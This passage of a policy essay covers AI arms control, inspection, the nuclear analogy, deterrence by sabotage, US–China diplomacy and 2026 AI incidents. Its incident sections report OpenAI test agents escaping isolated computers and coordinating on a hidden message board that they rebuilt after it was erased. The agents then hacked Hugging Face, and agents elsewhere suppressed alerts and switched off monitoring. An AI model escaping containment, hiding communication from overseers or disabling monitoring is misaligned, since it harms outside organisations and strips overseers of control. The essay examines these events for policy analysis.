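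Governments could lower the limit every year. The members of the Montreal Protocol can speed up cuts to a listed chemical without seeking every legislature's approval again, and an AI treaty would need a similar provision. But each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses and universities under inspection, and their data centres are smaller and harder to spot.

Developers can also make small models more capable by training them on a large model's answers, which takes much less computing than training the large model did. Hatz notes, citing Girish Sastry and his co-authors, that releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has no direct nuclear parallel. Unlike plutonium, the weights are a file that people can copy. Once they are public, anyone with enough chips to run the model can use it, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

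Limits on computing are therefore more useful for delaying an AI ability than for preventing it permanently. Delaying a dangerous model by two or three years could still be valuable if safety researchers used the time well.

### What inspection would give away

AI makes it harder to meet both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements, that monitoring should catch cheats and should not reveal secrets worth exploiting.

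In the earlier example, with an agreement worth 20 and undetected cheating worth 100, the chance of detection had to exceed 80 per cent. If a government believes that getting to superintelligence first is worth 1,000, the threshold rises to 98 per cent, so sampling ten chips, which would catch a large run 97 per cent of the time, isn't enough. The breach also has to be discovered before the run ends, which in this case takes about three months.

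An inspector of AI systems could learn an unusual amount. A Soviet inspector could look at an American missile but not take it, whereas someone with access to a model's weights might be able to copy the whole model. Training logs would reveal a developer's methods even if the weights stayed secret. A rival's armed forces could also use a list of data centres to choose targets.

Like the sensor at the missile factory gate, a fingerprint on a chip reveals almost nothing by itself about the model. Repeating the training is harder, because whoever does it needs the developer's code and data. The two governments might repeat it on a sealed computer that reports only whether the fingerprints match, but each would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the computer.

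Hatz also reports Jeffrey Ding's findings from nuclear history, which suggest that sharing knowledge about complex safety technology takes close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side may expose sensitive information. A state can warn a rival that a model has escaped from a test without revealing much about how the model works, but showing the rival how to prevent the escape may reveal a great deal.

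Even with perfect inspection, states would have trouble classifying AI systems as permitted or restricted. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by the neutrons it emitted. But the same chips can train a medical model and a model for cyberattacks on the same day. Hickey, another author in Hatz's review, concludes from the treaty that engineers should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. A limit on the total computing used in a training run avoids the need to classify systems, but it also restricts harmless models.

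### What the nuclear analogy is good for

Hatz examined 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. The analogy is most misleading when people treat it as a blueprint. Several authors suggest an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but most of the works that analyse the idea stress its limits. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI develops faster than institutions can respond, and governments don't share a view of the danger as they did after Hiroshima. The agency has also had trouble enforcing its rules.

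According to Hatz, the analogy is more helpful as a source of warnings and of concepts such as deterrence and stability. Toby Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. He concluded that an AI developer should not put off safety work until it is close to powerful AI while relying on secrecy to keep rivals behind, because even with wartime security, its main ideas would leak and competitors would remain close.

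Nuclear history also makes radical proposals easier to discuss. Emery-Xu and co-authors have revived the Baruch Plan's idea of international control and applied it to new technologies. They also propose an agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would let a limited number of states have advanced AI, set norms for its use and share the benefits. This would require less intrusive monitoring than a general ban, but the other states would again have to accept unequal status.

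Hatz's main conclusion is that these uses don't depend on AI closely resembling nuclear weapons. That is reasonable for concepts and proposals, which people can judge on their merits. It is less clear for warnings, because the Baruch Plan's failure in 1946 is a reason for caution only if whatever caused it is still present. Something similar arguably is. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the plan's failure that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead, and China could object on those grounds to an agreement that left the chip controls in place.

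The review probably gives a somewhat favourable picture of the analogy. Hatz left out works that discussed it without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, so the review probably under-represents writers who dismiss the comparison outright. The works she included all draw on a single nuclear age, which nobody can rerun to see which decisions mattered.

### Threats instead of an agreement

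In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way for rival states to restrain each other without a treaty. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, go as far as striking data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter every state from trying.

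Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that this already described the position of the leading AI powers, because large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. The idea is attractive because it doesn't require either government to trust the other or to let inspectors in. It might even make inspection more acceptable, since a state that fears sabotage has a reason to show that its project is harmless.

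The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because the triggers for a response differ. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and a state that suffers one has little left to lose by retaliating. Under MAIM, a government has to attack first, in response to a training run that may look like any other. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that seems harmless, especially while many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction.

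The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *d* that a rival's project will lead to lasting dominance, which it would count as a loss of 100. Sabotage would stop the project half of the time but might start a war, at a cost of 1,000. If the probability of war is *w*, sabotage is worthwhile only when

0.5 × 100*d* > 1,000*w*,

which simplifies to *w* < *d*/20. If the government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the project will succeed, it should attack only if the risk of war is below 1 per cent. If it is 90 per cent sure, it can accept a risk of up to 4.5 per cent. The threat therefore becomes more believable as the project gets closer to success, when there is also less time to stop it.

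Rendall and colleagues accept that a state might risk nuclear war if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, as the United States was prepared to do over Soviet missiles in Cuba. This makes the threat harder to dismiss, but it also means MAIM would work by recreating something like the Cuban missile crisis.

Sabotage may not work either. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme. A strike on a data centre would destroy chips, but the developer could keep copies of the model elsewhere and resume when it found more computing power. Believable threats of retaliation would also deter the attacks on which MAIM relies. Seth Baum and co-authors, whose work Hatz includes in her review, suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure.

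MAIM also would not prevent accidents in projects that no rival considered threatening enough to attack. It is meant to stop a state from trying to win outright, but two states could both stay within its limits and still cut precautions to keep up with each other.

### The diplomatic record

Governments have so far agreed mainly to talk and to warn one another. In February 2025, 61 countries, including China, signed a declaration at an AI summit in Paris, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. The United States and Britain refused to sign. U.S. Vice President J. D. Vance told the summit that regulation should encourage the technology, not strangle it.

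The United States later opened its own talks with China. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), after Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for the two countries to report incidents to each other. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

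Like the 1963 hotline and the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, the channel requires little of either government. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Without a definition, either government could decide that an embarrassing accident at home did not qualify. Other countries could detect the fallout from Chernobyl, but an AI accident releases nothing that a neighbour could detect.

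The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. These exchanges could gradually give them a shared body of evidence, but would not show either government what the other was building.

The day before Bessent's speech, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought governments and companies together to sign the Paris Call for AI safety and security. BetaKit lists six countries among its signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, though ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists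 the US Treasury secretary among the meeting's participants, along with the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

The developers promised to disclose the known risks of their models, have a way to shut the models down, and let qualified outsiders evaluate them. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. The signatories will also publish non-sensitive test results in a common format and a shared public collection, and will study whether to create a special mechanism for international cooperation.

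Agreed formats and public results provide roughly the shared evidence that the Montreal model requires. But the French presidency's statement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). A company that has signed loses nothing by leaving, and a state outside has no reason to join except to earn goodwill. The Paris Call also sets no limit on how capable a model may be or how fast companies may develop one.

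Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, Interfax-Ukraine reports, though he also said that governments had to manage AI's "bad elements" carefully. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted by Rediff (2026).

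The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because neither leader offered to limit his own country's developers. Xi's position was also easier to take, since China would probably gain from any agreement that slowed the country ahead in AI.

Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This extended a statement that Xi and President Biden made in 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons. No written statement from the talks includes the new understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It would be very hard to verify, because a satellite can't show whether an officer approved an attack after careful thought or accepted a computer's advice in two seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could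 come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The G20 includes most of the world's largest economies, so its members could in principle discuss a wider agreement there. But *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the United States had stripped the agenda of much of its substance and saw the summit mainly as a setting for that meeting. The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so the leaders have more urgent things to discuss than AI. Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, says it will put AI at the forefront.

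### Which parts of each model exist

| Part | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Montreal model** | |
| Shared evidence of the danger | Beginning, through common tests and reports |
| A safer substitute | None for the most capable general models |
| A penalty for staying out | Chip controls, but joining would not end them |
| Compensation for those who lose by joining | Proposals only |
| **Arms control model** | |
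| Something to count | Chips and data centres |
| An agreed limit | None |
| Inspection of each other's developers | None |
| A channel for warnings | Agreed in September, with its use undefined |

Some of the missing parts would be easier to supply for AI than they were for ozone. The Montreal Protocol needed at least eleven members to take effect, but an AI treaty could start with two, because most of the leading developers are in the United States or China. Each country could make its restraint conditional on the other's, and each would expect the other to speed up again if it withdrew.

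The American chip rules come closest to serving both models. Besides imposing a penalty, they require operators of data centres abroad to identify their customers, and they require companies based in the United States that receive advanced chips in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, to report every month. An international inspectorate would want much the same information. But only the American government receives it, and it mostly concerns computing outside the United States and China. It would not let China check on OpenAI, or let the United States check on a Chinese company that trains its models at home on Chinese chips.

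## Whether AI incidents have prompted an institutional response

Neither AI developers nor their governments have agreed to a limit on AI development. Some people expect that a small AI disaster would lead them to cooperate where persuasion has not. The incidents of 2026 are a first test of that expectation.

### The warning-shot argument

*What happened*, a newsletter post about the July attack on Hugging Face, describes warning shots as AI-linked incidents that show that similar but worse events are possible, even if they do little harm themselves. It calls a warning shot "clean" if AI is unambiguously at the centre. The hope is that a clean warning shot would persuade developers and governments to accept limits they now resist. In the worked example with two developers, it would do this by convincing the optimist that the risk is high.

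The argument has four premises:

1. Society survives the harm and can still act.
2. People trace the harm to AI.
3. Rivals draw the same lesson from it.
4. Suitable rules follow before the next serious harm.

Each of the four conditions can be fairly likely even when all four are unlikely to hold together. Suppose society has a 90 per cent chance of surviving an incident. If it does, there is a 60 per cent chance that people trace the harm to AI, then a 50 per cent chance that rivals agree on the lesson, and then a 40 per cent chance that suitable rules arrive in time. The chance that the incident leads to those rules is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 11 per cent.

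Each further incident would be another chance to prompt suitable rules, but it would also carry a 10 per cent risk of harm that society doesn't survive. Within three incidents, there is a 26 per cent chance that one leads to suitable rules and a 24 per cent chance that an unsurvivable one comes first. These figures are invented, but they show why waiting for a disaster to prompt better rules is risky even if most disasters are small.

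### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack began during a test of how well several OpenAI models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and was running them on supposedly isolated computers. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way onto the internet to look for answers, and they shared what they learned on a hidden message board. On 11 July some of them broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

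According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had the answers they needed. They kept going because they had misjudged how OpenAI would mark the test, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed that agents were leaving each other messages, but the people who dealt with a related outage on 5 July didn't understand how much the agents were communicating. Their repairs happened to erase the agents' message board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had built another board. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

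Anthropic later disclosed that a search of its records had found three similar cases, in which its models had escaped from tests and hacked outside organisations. Meta disclosed another case on 6 August. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also lists an intrusion into an Australian government website among the incidents that came to light.

The July attack was survivable and people traced it to AI, but they learned whose AI it was only because OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company made the connection the next day and disclosed it on 21 July. If OpenAI had stayed silent, investigators might have spent months looking for a criminal gang or a foreign government. A developer that expects a lawsuit may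 be slower to come forward, unless the law punishes concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

### Why people ignored earlier incidents

*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, another newsletter post, argues that little about the July attack was new. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its Claude model to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful operations. Congress responded with a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.

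Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, including some about victims of domestic violence. The breach did far more harm than the attack on Hugging Face but received much less attention. As with the historical disasters, the amount of harm does little to explain the response.

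The post suggests that presentation explains the difference. OpenAI stressed that its incident mattered, whereas Anthropic had described an earlier model's escape deep in a 244-page document. That is plausible, but the cases also differed in whether there was a hacker to blame. Officials could treat the attack on Mexico as an ordinary crime committed with a better tool because a person directed it, whereas nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

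### The November outages

In less than a week in mid-November 2026, failures hit several of the most widely used computer systems in the United States. President Trump told reporters, "It's fine." Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said it was not a cyberattack. The table lists the operators' explanations and what people said about AI's role, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* and Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026).

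| What failed | Operator's explanation | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email | A problem during an earlier network upgrade | Microsoft says none |
| Flights nationwide | A new router and too much data; root cause unclear | The transportation secretary says his agency's AI tool played none |
| JPMorgan Chase banking | A software bug | Disputed |
| Apple services | An internal update | Not established |
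| National Security Agency (NSA) internal network | Routine maintenance | Clayton says staff were fixing a flaw found with heavy use of AI |

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, thought AI had contributed indirectly to the banking and NSA outages, because AI models now find software flaws so quickly that companies and agencies rush to install many fixes at once, and their systems can't handle them. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that his office told Fortune that badly installed fixes had caused the outages. Three unnamed sources told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had said much the same to Congress, but *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that The Next Web had not verified this.

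JPMorgan's explanation and Warner's could both be true, because a hasty fix can introduce a bug. Companies are under pressure to fix security flaws. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 of them, compared with about 170 a year earlier, and Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed. This pressure makes Warner's explanation plausible, but it doesn't show what caused any particular outage.

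Experts also disagreed about whether the outages needed an explanation beyond coincidence. T. J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, said it was statistically improbable for so many critical systems to fail by coincidence. Rob Karas, an official at the federal cybersecurity agency, compared that week with the previous 52 and found that outages were up only slightly, according to MeriTalk (2026).

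Whether six outages in a week are surprising depends on how common such outages are. Suppose they happen independently. If they average one a week, only about 3 per cent of years would include a week with six or more. If they average three a week, almost every year would. However, Karas counted outages across the internet, so his figures don't rule out an unusual cluster of very large ones.

Even if Warner is right, it isn't obvious what the government should do, whereas the remedy was much clearer after the *Titanic* sank. Amit Shah, the head of an AI company, told Fortune that the problem was how people installed the fixes. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance saw the disruption as a phase companies had to go through, like closing a bridge to repair a crack. The government could rebuild its cybersecurity agency, which has lost more than 1,000 employees since Trump took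 office. A supporter of pacing could argue that slower AI development would give engineers time to test their fixes, but an opponent could reply that engineers need the best AI as soon as possible to find flaws before attackers do.

### What followed, and why

The July attack on Hugging Face can't have prompted Illinois's law on AI audits, because the governor signed it on 6 July, five days before the agents broke in and two weeks before OpenAI disclosed its part. Even responses that came after the attack may have had other causes.

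| Response | Date in 2026 | Did the attack cause it? | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit law | 6 July | No | Yes, developers it covers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July | Probably affected the timing | No, still in committee |
| Letter from 15 state attorneys general | 3 August | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's first training pause | August | Partly | No, ended |
| Review by METR and Redwood Research | Published 26 August | Yes | No, finished |
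| California's investigation and subpoena | September | Yes | OpenAI, which has to respond |
| OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors | November | Partly | OpenAI, within narrow terms |
| California's lawsuit | 16 November | Yes | No one unless a court rules |

OpenAI acted quickest, with a voluntary pause. Holland & Knight report that it suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and work on its next model, Astra. OpenAI said it was responding to the attack and to Astra's capabilities. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause in training models for release lasted two weeks, and its largest planned training run resumed on 28 August. OpenAI later decided not to release Astra's successor because that model didn't stay within the scope of its tasks.

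OpenAI commissioned an outside review from METR and Redwood Research but asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The review left out late May, when OpenAI first missed the signs, and the week after 13 July, when OpenAI's agents were breaking into the company's own network.

State officials have applied the most pressure. The 15 attorneys general, all Republicans, wrote to OpenAI, telling it to preserve its records and stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show that the tests were safe. On the same day, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to Sam Altman to ask for a briefing. But neither letter could make OpenAI change its practices.

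California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. He also claims that the attack was one of 80 known incidents, according to *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (CBS News). OpenAI replies that he is singling it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. If so, an order against OpenAI alone would leave much of the danger in place, but it might also warn the other companies what to expect.

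### A bill that might miss its own case

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a powerful AI system. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day.

As drafted, the bill might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The July attack began in a test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI never planned to release. *What happened* identifies testing as the gap in the existing rules, because nothing outside the company governed how it had to isolate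 a model during such tests, when it had to stop one, or whether it had to notify a third party harmed by the test.

A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a June draft, so much of its text predates the attack. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers, and so might have replaced some state rules with weaker ones. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive.

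Congress had passed neither bill by the beginning of December. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that there was almost no chance left to act before the November elections, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted that Trump still opposed regulation. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January will have to be reintroduced.

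Prospects for an institutional response may be better after the midterm elections. Democrats won both chambers, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The poll doesn't show that the July attack changed many votes, because people also object to data centres for other reasons. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

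It is too early to say that Congress has failed. Less than five months have passed since the attack, and the 1938 drug law came about eight months after the elixir deaths. But so far most of the response has been pressure on one company, and the measures that could bind the whole industry are still drafts.

### Did rivals learn the same lesson?

American developers largely agreed that the attack was serious. OpenAI said it showed a need to pace capabilities when safeguards fall behind, and Amodei cited it in his September essay as evidence that existing safeguards were insufficient. This agreement probably contributed to the promises of embedded evaluators, but it did not lead to a common limit.

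There is less evidence that governments learned the same lesson. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September doesn't show that either government now thinks development should slow down.

An incident can also teach people that AI is powerful as well as dangerous. In the worked example, a developer that races alone wins 10 if there is no disaster. Suppose the July attack convinces both developers that the risk is 20 per cent, but also raises the value of winning to *W*. Racing against a rival that paces then pays better than joint pacing if

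0.8*W* − 4 > 6,

or *W* > 12.5. An increase of more than a quarter in the prize would therefore cancel the effect of the warning, and the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma.

A military planner might well read the attack this way, because agents that can break into a company without instructions might also break into an enemy's networks. Uncertainty about who is responsible adds to the danger. For several days, Hugging Face did not know whose AI had attacked it. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, its government might have suspected an American operation and responded before the developer found out what its agents had done.

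An incident can also help a rival developer. When Hugging Face's staff asked leading American models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff used GLM-5.2, a less capable open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Hugging Face said it didn't regard this as an argument against safeguards, but other companies might conclude that they should keep an unrestricted model available.

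### Whether AI breaks the historical pattern

Sceptics of the warning-shot argument say that people may not get the chance to learn from the first large AI disaster the way they learned from the *Titanic*. If an AI system could disable the institutions that would respond to it, it might do so the first time it got out of control.

One reply is that less capable systems will fail first, and events in 2026 support this. OpenAI's agents left traces for weeks before the attack, and other developers found similar cases once they looked. But warnings may become harder to see as systems improve. California's complaint cites an OpenAI report from October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. It also cites OpenAI research that found more capable models harder to supervise. Small, visible failures are therefore encouraging only if developers can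 still detect the serious ones.

A second objection is that AI may improve faster than governments can legislate. *What happened* quotes an April 2026 letter from the British government, which said frontier capabilities were doubling every four months. At that rate, they would quadruple in the eight months the American drug law took and grow 64-fold in two years. A system with twice the measured capability isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, but a rule based on what models can do today could soon be out of date.

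Legislators can reduce this problem by regulating what developers do instead of naming particular capabilities. The safety requirement in the 1938 drug law worked this way, so it also covered drugs not yet invented. A duty to report every escape from a test, or to admit inspectors to the laboratory, would apply to later models too. It would not entirely solve the problem of time, because an inspector who finds a danger still needs the power to act before the next model is ready.

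Fear of losing a race could also make governments less willing to slow down after a disaster. The Cuban missile crisis is some evidence against this, since it frightened both sides into cooperating. But each leader knew who had placed the missiles and what the other could do with them. After an AI incident, governments may disagree about who caused it and how dangerous the system was.

### Preparing without hoping for a disaster

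Even people who doubt that a warning shot will be enough can prepare for one by having a bill ready, as supporters of the 1938 drug law did. Existing drafts also let members of Congress respond quickly in 2026, but the gap in the AI Kill Switch Act shows that a quick proposal can fail to address the problem. Drafters could test a bill against known incidents by asking whether it would have applied to the attack on Hugging Face and what it would have required OpenAI to do in May.

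Preparing also means deciding in advance who will investigate. In November, officials, companies and outside experts offered competing explanations, and the public had no independent account to compare them with. A new caucus of House members plans to assess the causes of AI failures and advise Congress on how to respond. This work would be more useful if done by a body with technical staff and a legal right to companies' records, like those that investigate air accidents.

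There is also a moral objection to relying on disaster. The people harmed would not have agreed to suffer for better policy, and some might have had nothing to do with AI. *What happened* therefore says that people should not hope for warning shots or cause them. Expecting one and preparing for it is different, because having a bill ready doesn't make an accident more likely.

The objection is serious even for someone who judges only by results. Suppose a disaster would cause 100 units of harm and raise the chance of a good law by 10 percentage points, and the law would prevent 500 units of future harm. The expected benefit is only 50, so the disaster makes things worse. A larger benefit could reverse the calculation, but it would still be better to raise the chance of the law without the disaster. Someone who believes that only a disaster will produce the law may also put less effort into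 preventing small accidents, or be tempted to exaggerate them. Blaming AI for an outage that turns out to have been caused by a router, for example, would make officials less likely to believe the next warning.
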